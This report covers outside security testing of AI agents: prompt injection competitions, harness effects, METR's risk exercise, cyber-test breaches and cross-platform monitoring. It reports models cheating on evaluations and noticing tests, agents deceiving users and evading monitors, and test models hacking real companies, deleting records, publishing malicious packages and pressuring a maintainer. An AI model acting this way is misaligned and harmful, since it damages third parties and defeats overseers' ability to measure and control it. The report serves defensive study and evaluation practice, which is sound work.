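An attacker who fails can usually try again. In 50 attempts, an attacker has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success against product A and a 64 per cent chance against product B, according to the earlier formula for repeated independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. B still looks safer, but a customer who needs to keep out a determined attacker shouldn't rely on either.

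Real attack attempts aren't independent of each other, partly because attackers learn. In the Arena, one entrant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who finds a template like that is much more likely to succeed on the next attempt than the average success rate implies.

Weaknesses also cluster in particular scenarios. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 60 times. Those successes fell in 13 of the main competition's 37 scenarios, compared with about 30 if they had been spread at random. Uneven effort by the entrants may explain part of the gap, but the model was probably much harder to beat in some scenarios than in others. If so, a formula that uses the average rate will overstate the danger where the model is strong and understate it where the model is weak.

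A better test lets the attacker keep trying and records both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Gray Swan tested Beam this way with Shade, an automated attacker that learns from earlier attacks and made up to 200 attempts per scenario. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says prompt injection attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios. In Reflection's own test, which used a single fixed message, Beam failed in only about 3 per cent of episodes.

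An automated attacker trained against one vendor's model may also make that model look weaker than a rival that is no more secure. Gray Swan trained this version of Shade's prompt injection attacker against Claude models, and Reflection warns readers to be cautious about using the results to compare models.

### Changing the harness or the scoring rule

The clearest recent example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of general ability in which an AI system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9 per cent in a second harness that kept its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories.

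The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the difference. At the same maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the first harness and 98.6 per cent in the second. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra appeared. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it argued that the same two features made a large difference to its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Vendors have an interest in favourable settings, but the objection had some merit because users may well have those features switched on. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels. Results from the standard harness show how models compare through the same minimal interface, while results with the features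 enabled show what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8 per cent.

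Small changes to a harness can also reverse a security ranking. Reflection tested its 11 models with and without a short instruction to treat tool output as data and never as orders. Without the instruction, attackers succeeded in 43.4 per cent of episodes against Inkling 1T and 32.5 per cent against GPT-OSS-120B. With it, the rates fell to 1.1 and 5.2 per cent respectively, so Inkling 1T went from the weaker of the two to the stronger. The attack was a single fixed message, and an attacker who knew about the instruction might have found a way around it.

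Scoring rules can matter even more than the harness. METR measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR published three estimates:

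| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs isn't a neutral compromise, because it removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR already had a standard rule and published the alternative estimates too, so readers can see how much the result depends on the choice of rule. A tester who chose the rule after seeing the scores could have made Sol look either ordinary or extraordinary.

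### Public competitions and shared tests

Gray Swan and AISI held their first large competition for attacking agents in 2025, which lasted a month and covered 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public platform on which entrants attacked agents for money, under conditions meant to resemble real use. Gray Swan shared the $171,800 prize pool among 161 people. Entrants made 1.8 million prompt injection attacks and caused more than 60,000 violations of the agents' rules, a success rate of about 3.3 per cent. The researchers then built a benchmark from the data, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time. The competition's rate is lower because it includes every failed idea that people tried.

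The late 2025 Arena was smaller, with 464 entrants and $40,000 in prizes, but it covered a wider range of work. Its agents used business tools, wrote code and operated a computer through its screen. Entrants successfully attacked every model at least once. Attack success rates ran from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models weren't reliably safer. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order on each entrant's screen to discourage entrants from targeting particular companies. Entrants could still choose where to spend their effort, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

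Afterwards, the organisers tried a selection of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks from a weak product and uses them on a strong one will therefore make the strong one look safer than it is. Competitions avoid this by letting people attack each model directly. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions because real attackers also adapt to the defences they face.

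Human entrants may still miss a lot. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and set it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the Arena. Help Net Security reported in *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios, while people had succeeded in only a small share. These are OpenAI's own figures, and outsiders can't easily check them because they can't use GPT-Red. If the figures are right, a product that does well against volunteers could still do badly against a well-funded attacker with its own model.

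Gray Swan has repeated the Arena several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. By November, Gray Swan had also started IPI Black, a three-week contest in which people attack agents in the harnesses that vendors ship. Reflection, which is co-funding the contest with other developers, calls it the most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

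On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports large differences between products tested by the same method. Prompt injection attackers, given up to 15 attempts, compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. Reward hacking rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to more than 60 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, across only 25 scenarios. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the models near the top may be.

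Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, and it created 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. The poor score for an Nvidia model is some evidence that the partnership hasn't biased the results in Nvidia's favor.

| Test | What the attackers did | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
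| First Gray Swan and AISI competition, 2025 | 1.8 million attacks on 22 models | About 3.3 per cent of attacks |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | About 272,000 attempts on 13 models | 0.5 to 8.5 per cent of attempts, by model |
| Reflection's larger test, November 2026 | One fixed message in each of 949 episodes per model, for 11 models | 0 to 43.4 per cent of episodes, by model |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker, December 2026 | Up to 15 attacks | 2.3 to 94.3 per cent compromised, by model |

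A buyer can compare products within a row of this table but not between rows, because the rows differ in the models, the strength of the attackers and what counts as one attempt.

### One method at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI using the same method. METR asked whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Each company gave METR access to its internal models and answered a questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used them and how it monitored them.

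METR tested the AI agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were clearly weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, part of the evidence on motive, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' wishes. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. Agents often broke rules to finish a hard task or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps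 to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitors caught many instances of bad behaviour but varied in quality. In the three-week exercise at Anthropic, METR's researcher played a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The researcher also kept private notes while planning, and monitors that could read those notes would have caught the scheme almost at once. METR thought current models would struggle to hide such a plan because they had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks.

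METR found that a small rogue deployment was plausible, but that agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

The shared method doesn't let readers rank the four companies. METR kept its separate reports on each one private, and the incident list would make a misleading league table:

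- 18 incidents came from METR's own tests, and METR chose the ones it found most interesting.
- 21 came from documents that Anthropic had published about its models.
- Three came from an OpenAI blog post.
- Two came from companies that METR didn't name.

Nearly half the incidents on the list come from Anthropic because it published more detail, so ranking companies by number of incidents would make Anthropic look worse for disclosing more. At that point, METR had also run the exercise with the monitors only at Anthropic, so there was no equivalent result for the other three companies.

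The common method does give later work a baseline. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI updated its answers to the main questions from the earlier exercise. Repeating the questions makes it easier to see how one company has changed, even if METR never publicly compares it with another.

### How a fair test goes wrong

Vendors can tune their products to a test without making them much safer. OpenAI trains its released models on GPT-Red's attacks and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attempts. One technique that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time works on Sol less than 10 per cent of the time. These are probably real improvements. But the 0.05 per cent figure comes from testing against the attacker used to train the model, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red did not test for.

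Outside testers face the same problem when they share their findings. After the Arena, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. Developers need these to repair faults, but once they have them, the attacks no longer measure how a product handles new ones. Gray Swan therefore writes new scenarios for every round. A tester can also keep a second set of attacks secret and compare a product's results on the two sets. If the product improves only on the shared set, the vendor has probably trained it to resist those particular attacks.

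Vendors can also withdraw, as the terms of the *Frontier Risk Report* allowed. If the vendors of the weakest products withdraw before publication, the results make the market look better than it is. When a product is already on sale, the tester can usually buy access and continue. For unreleased models, the best protection is to name the participants before testing begins and report any who drop out.

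Some misleading results come from broken tasks. A task may be impossible, or a flaw may let a model score without doing the work, as METR found with Sol. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play its games, which showed that people could solve them. Security testers can similarly check that a person can finish each harmless task and that a deliberately unprotected agent falls for each attack. They also need to look for technical failures. In the Arena, one model's count of successful attacks stopped rising for a while because entrants couldn't reach it, and a reader might have mistaken the outage for good security. Faulty test environments have also let agents reach real systems, which is a more serious problem than a wrong score.

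The hardest failure to rule out is that a model behaves well because it has noticed the test. METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment. NPR quoted OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote in an open statement that researchers were losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. A comparison could therefore rank the model that is best at recognising tests above one that is safer in everyday use. Realistic tasks help, as does access to the model's written reasoning, where a tester can look for signs that it suspects a test. However, outsiders rarely get that access for a product already on sale.

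## Keeping an outside test from causing harm

A test of how well an AI agent can attack computers is dangerous if the agent can reach real ones. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during tests built by an outside company, Irregular.

When a developer hires an outside tester, things can go wrong at either organization. The developer owns the model, while the tester may own the network, the accounts and the logs, so each can assume the other has checked something that neither has. Developers also often switch off safeguards for these tests to learn what the model itself can do. The sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the test runs, may then be the only barrier between the model and the internet.

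### The breaches in Irregular's tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes what it found. In each case, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information, an exercise known as capture the flag. Anthropic's instructions said that the model had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it did have access, and three organisations suffered the effects:

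- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in the Python language. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into more of its systems.
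- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on the first day of the search and had found the three incidents by the second day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

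Irregular warned OpenAI on 29 July that in one of its tests, too, the name of a fictional target matched a real web address. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that a model had broken into the real website and used credentials it found to operate it. Meta disclosed a similar incident a day later. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reported that Irregular had notified Meta and that Meta promised a full retrospective. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* cites a report in The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the other company's internal systems.

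In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's July search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

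Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September it thought the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped on its own the first time, continued the attack in most reruns. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to stop if a sandbox lets it reach real systems.

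Gemini entered the systems of three companies during an Irregular test in May, and one of them shared its name with a fictional target, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information, according to Kerns (2026), *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew. It did not announce the breaches itself because, it said, Gemini had stopped each time and the safety checks had therefore worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That is a weak reason, since Gemini had already entered the companies' systems without their permission.

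### What Irregular said

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, later in August. The account focuses on one test, in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name, and their background check missed a little-known web address that matched it. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests that includes thousands of simulations.

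The post did not satisfy outside experts. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that it gave no dates for the fixes and no way to check them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he told The Record in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The post also gave no total number of incidents. It traced the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic had said its three incidents each involved a different scenario.

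Irregular's silence about Google is also hard to reconcile with its post, in which it said it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly. Google didn't comment until weeks later. Irregular has since said that it told every affected developer in late July, but in early August it declined to say whether any other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, in which case its clients' contracts kept the public from learning how far the problem had spread.

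Several developers used the same tester, which spread the fault among them but also helped warn them about it. Anthropic contacted Irregular about the breaches, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later.

### When the tester leaves the internet on

The UK's AISI had a different problem in July, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a test in which agents attacked a simulated network. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

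In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

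AISI's instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack but did not specify what the agents could do on the internet. Some instructions also contained errors that made the task look impossible without breaking the limits. These flaws only partly explain why agents broke the limits, because they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI noticed the problem much sooner than the companies in the Irregular cases did. Its security staff saw unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within an hour, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

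| Models | When it happened | How it came to light | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic found it in August | September |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | From April | Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July | 30 July |
| Gemini | May | Irregular says it told affected developers in late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | By 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
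| Muse Spark | By late July | Irregular told Meta | 5 August |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security staff saw unusual traffic on 28 July | 4 August |

The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that there was no sign Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents. Anthropic found them itself, but only after another company's accident prompted it to look.

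### Running the next test more safely

Anthropic kept its external cyber tests of unreleased models on hold while it worked on new rules. It announced that the tests had resumed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. Every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows internally. The practices cover much of what a tester and client should settle before a dangerous test, although most of the precautions make the test slower or less realistic.

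The first step is to cut the sandbox off from the internet by default. Anthropic permits one outside connection, to the service that runs the model, and wants the access keys for that service kept outside the sandbox. Real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may understate what a model could do for them. The tester can recover some realism by copying tools and web pages into the sandbox beforehand. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will consider allowing it and will work with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of bounds. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time, and it is building finer controls on which connections its agents can make.

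Someone who did not build the sandbox should then check that it is sealed. In Irregular's tests, neither company knew that the connection was open. Anthropic requires a check before every evaluation and wants the model to try to escape first, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The same check should confirm that the task can be solved within bounds and that no fictional name has since become a real web address. These checks mainly take time and do little to reduce realism, but a tester with 48 hours has little time to spare. Web addresses reserved for testing would remove the naming problem, but a model might detect from them that it was in a test.

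The model also needs clear limits. Anthropic wants testers to name the permitted targets and actions and to phrase each boundary as an instruction, such as not to access the internet. In the Irregular tests, the models were instead told that there was no internet access, which turned out to be false. A criminal would not set such limits, so a test with strict instructions reveals less about what a model would do for someone who wanted to cause damage.

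Any accounts the agent uses should hold no money or real data, give no access to other systems and expire when the test ends. In AISI's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token for the software site GitHub that another developer's agent had left in public. These restrictions make some tests less convincing, because a new account with no history looks suspicious and an imitation payment service won't behave exactly like a real one.

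During the run, a monitor has to watch what the agent does and be able to stop it. This is harder than ordinary security monitoring because, as Irregular points out, the logs of a cyber test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. Anthropic therefore requires a monitor that checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the permitted scope. Reasoning alone can be misleading. New monitors that Anthropic tried, which review a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. However, a live monitor will stop some legitimate runs by mistake. If it does so most often when a model tries something unusual, the test will underrate the most inventive models.

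The tester and client should also agree on who can stop a run. Either side should be able to do so without waiting for the other. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so someone has to be on duty overnight. The agent should also have a way to stop, which the early Opus 4.6 appears to have lacked. Some agents will then stop before finishing tasks they could have completed, so the tester should record these stops separately from failures.

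Finally, the contract should set a deadline for telling anyone harmed. OpenAI has promised clearer procedures for notifying people after an incident, but none of the companies has published a time limit. Three days looks feasible, since Anthropic took that long to notify the organisations after identifying its first three incidents. The time should count from when someone confirms that the agent reached a real system, even if the investigation has barely begun. The contract should also let the tester warn victims and other clients without the developer's permission. A deadline doesn't make the test less realistic, although the tester may have to retire a scenario once its details become public.

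## Monitoring agents that work across several platforms

AISI caught its runaway agents because its security staff could watch the traffic leaving a test machine. A business that uses agents for everyday work rarely has one place to watch, because each platform logs only its own part of a task. These logs are of limited use until someone combines them. The business can do this itself or pay either a monitoring company such as Zenity or one of the large platforms to do it.

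### One task, three logs

Suppose an employee at a manufacturer asks an agent on Microsoft's Copilot platform to deal with an email that appears to be from a supplier. The email is fake and contains hidden instructions to replace the supplier's bank details. The agent asks a second vendor's agent to check the supplier, then enters the new account number in the manufacturer's accounting software, so the next payment goes to a thief.

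Microsoft's log covers the first step. According to Microsoft's documentation, a Copilot audit record can include the user, the time, the agent's name and version, and the model. It also identifies each file or email that Copilot opened and flags any prompt injection that Microsoft's software detected there. If the software misses an attack, the email carrying it will look like any other in the log. The record gives ID numbers for the messages between the employee and the agent but not their text. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says a separate product attempts to retrieve the conversation. An undated Microsoft training page says Copilot records don't identify the device.

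The second step goes through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google published in 2025 so that agents from different vendors could pass work to each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The manufacturer can record its request, the task's ID and stages, and the answer, but it learns nothing about the second agent's tools, memory, model or plan. If that agent checked the supplier by reading a website the thief had set up, only the second vendor's log might show it, and the manufacturer may have no right to see that log. The protocol also lets an agent answer a simple request without creating a task, which leaves no task ID to look up later.

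Accounting programs typically record which account changed a field, when, and the old and new values. Because the agent was using the employee's access, the log may show that the employee changed the bank details. Okta argues that "who did what?" becomes hard to answer when agents act for users across several applications. Okta sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the claim fits this case.

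| Log | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| First platform | The employee, the agent, the email's ID and any attack that the platform detected | The text of the conversation, and what happened on other systems |
| Exchange with the second vendor's agent | The request, usually a task ID, the task's stages and the answer | How the second agent reached its answer |
| Accounting software | The account that made the change, the time, and the old and new bank details | The email, and possibly the fact that an agent was involved |

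An auditor who reads only the accounting log will see an authorised employee making a routine change. To discover the fraud, someone has to connect that change to the email.

### From separate logs to one chain

The manufacturer first needs a list of its agents. Staff install coding agents on their laptops, departments buy software that contains agents, and engineers build their own in the cloud. No single source covers all of these, so the company has to combine several, such as invoices, the platforms' administration pages, scans of staff devices and network traffic to AI services.

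Each agent then needs its own identity (an account and permissions) and an owner (a named employee who answers for it). If the agent had used its own account, the accounting log would have shown that software changed the bank details. When an agent has to borrow an employee's access, the records should name both the agent and the person. The owner can often tell quickly whether an unusual action makes sense, while a security analyst in another department may not be able to.

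The third step is to collect the records, which isn't always set up by default. Microsoft says its Copilot records reach one of its main threat-hunting tools only if the customer has switched on a connector. The customer also has to check that records keep arriving. OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project that develops common formats for software records, warns that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system has stopped reporting. One remedy is to have every source send a harmless test event at regular intervals and raise an alarm if one doesn't arrive.

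Next, the company converts the records to one format, since one log may identify an agent by its ID, another by its name and a third only by its user. It also has to convert all times to the same time zone.

The company can then link the events into a chain. This works best when every system passes on the same reference number, called a trace ID. The first agent's software creates the ID and attaches it to each request, and every system that receives it records it in its own log. In the example, the second vendor might discard the ID, and the accounting software might have nowhere to put it. The company would then have to link the events using the A2A task ID, the supplier's number and the time of each event. Time alone is weak evidence at a large company. If agents take a million actions a day, about 12 happen every second, so a change two seconds after an email was opened may have nothing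 to do with that email.

Once the events are linked, the company can look for combinations that don't appear in any single log. Employees read outside emails and update bank details every day, so an alert for either alone would be useless. But a rule could flag any task in which an agent reads an outside email and then changes where money goes. It would catch the fraud even if nobody had recognised the hidden instruction.

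The last step is the response, which the company should plan in advance. Someone must have the authority to pause the agent, withdraw its credentials, hold the payment and call the owner. The manufacturer can ask the second vendor's agent to cancel its work, but Ghumare notes that A2A returns an error if the task has already finished. Cancelling wouldn't restore the old bank details, so someone also has to reverse the change.

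### A shared format that is still changing

Converting records is much easier if suppliers use the same names for things. OpenTelemetry is developing conventions for AI agents that set standard names for an agent's ID and version, the conversation, the model, and operations such as calling another agent or using a tool. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording full messages optional, which protects privacy but means many records will lack the text an investigator wants.

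The conventions are unfinished. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that the project had moved all of its AI conventions into a separate repository. The move lets them develop at their own pace. As of 21 August, the new repository still carried the label "Development" and had no official release (Wang, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026). A company that adopts the conventions now should record which version each system uses and expect changes.

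Products that claim to support the conventions also vary in how well they follow them. Zach Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, ranked 13 tools and libraries in a May talk, *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026). He found that Langfuse and OpenInference replaced the standard names with their own, and that Spring AI used the standard names but sent every value, including numbers, as text. He rated Pydantic AI, AWS Strands and Microsoft Agent Framework among the best. The ranking is his personal judgement, and Datadog sells a product that competes with some of the tools, but anyone can check his examples in the raw records.

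If a tool uses the wrong name for a field, the dashboard shows zero and gives no error. Of the faults Groves describes, this is the most worrying for security, because a rule that searches for an agent by its standard ID would likewise find nothing and raise no alert. Groves also warns that one system that doesn't follow the conventions can break the whole chain. He advises buyers to inspect the records their own systems produce rather than trust claims of compatibility. Even a correctly named field can hold the wrong value. Software can reach several companies' models through OpenAI's interface, so OpenTelemetry cautions that the recorded provider may differ from the real one.

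### Where to collect the records

A company can collect records at four points, and they differ in what they can stop as well as in what they capture.

| Collection point | What it captures | What it misses | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform audit log | Users, agents and files on that platform | Other vendors' systems, and often the text of messages | Nothing by itself, though the platform may have separate controls |
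| Network gateway | Requests to models and tools that pass through it | Work inside the agent, and traffic that takes another route | Requests that pass through it |
| Software on the device | Programs, files and connections on a laptop or server | Agents that run in a vendor's cloud | Programs and connections on that device |
| Instrumentation in the agent's code | Each step that the developers choose to record, including planning and tool use | The inner workings of agents that the company buys | A step, if the developers add a check before it |

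Platform logs are the easiest to start with because the platform creates them automatically. They mostly help people find out what happened afterwards.

A gateway sits between agents and the services they use, so it can cover many agents without changing their code. Wang, whose employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway, acknowledges that it misses planning, searches and tool use inside an application, as well as any calls that bypass it. A company can reduce the number of bypassing calls by blocking every other route to AI services, but this risks breaking tools that staff depend on.

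Device software is the best way to find agents that employees have installed themselves. Instrumentation, code that makes an agent report its own steps, gives the fullest account of how the agent came to take an action. However, developers have to add and maintain this code, and an agent that can edit its own code might be able to switch it off. Agents may also write false records, so it is safer to compare their records with a second source.

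In the bank fraud, device software would probably have detected nothing, because both agents ran in the cloud. A gateway that carried the agent's traffic could have held the request to the accounting software. The best place to stop the fraud may have been the accounting software, which could refuse any change to bank details until a second employee had phoned the supplier. That rule doesn't depend on a monitor detecting the fraud, and it also stops people who attempt the same fraud.

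### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 20 of them harmful. The company buys a monitor that catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. These figures are invented, but they would be good for a real product.

The monitor raises 19 true alerts, because 95 per cent of 20 is 19. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 999,980 harmless actions, which adds about 1,000 false alerts. Fewer than 2 per cent of the alerts are true:

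19 / (19 + 1,000) ≈ 1.9%

If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes about 170 hours, or the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Few companies would pay for that, and analysts who dismiss 50 false alerts for every true one may start dismissing the true ones too. If the monitor blocked actions automatically, it would interrupt about 1,000 pieces of legitimate work every day.

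A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose the company investigates an alert only if a separate check confirms it, and the check confirms 90 per cent of the true alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones. About 17 true and 10 false alerts remain, so 63 per cent are true. One analyst could handle them in four and a half hours. However, the company now misses about three harmful actions a day instead of one.

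This result depends on how the company measured the 1 per cent. A vendor may have tested its check on ordinary activity, but here the check examines only actions that have already triggered the first monitor. Whatever made those unusual actions look suspicious the first time may do so again. If the second check confirms half of the false alerts, about 500 remain and the company still needs about ten analysts.

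Two signals are unlikely to be independent if they come from the same AI model or the same log. At the end of a financial year, for example, staff may update hundreds of suppliers' records at once, and two monitors that look for unusual activity would both raise false alarms. An attacker's hidden text that causes one AI monitor to treat a change as approved by a manager may also mislead another monitor that reads the same text.

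A better pair of monitors would use different evidence. The first could examine the agent's actions, while the second could check whether the new bank account matches a number the supplier confirmed by phone. The company should then measure how well the second monitor performs on alerts the first has actually raised, including the false ones.

Grouping actions into tasks reduces the analysts' work only if the monitor uses the extra context to make better decisions, as the rule about outside emails and bank details does. Suppose the million actions belong to 50,000 tasks of 20 actions each. If every harmless action has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 2 per cent of the tasks will contain at least one, and the analysts will still have almost 1,000 tasks to examine.

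### Misuse split among several models

A company can link the actions of its own agents because it has a right to most of the records. AI developers have more trouble linking the actions of criminals who split their work among several companies' models.

In 2024, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* how this could work. They gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a harmful task to a capable model with strong safeguards, and the parts it would refuse to a weaker model with fewer safeguards. The combination succeeded much more often than either model alone, even though the stronger model never broke its rules. The models are now old, but the method should still work wherever a well-protected model is more capable than an unprotected one.

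Researchers have since worked on detecting split tasks. One approach is to judge a user's requests as a growing sequence, so that a question that seems harmless alone can become suspicious because of the questions before it. This helps if the attacker keeps using one account at one company, but if the requests are spread over three companies, each company sees only part of the sequence.

Developers' threat reports suggest that real attackers do something similar. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state split its work within one company's model into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. OpenAI has described other groups that used ChatGPT alongside rival companies' models. These reports show that the practice exists but not how common it is, because each developer can see only what happens on its own service.

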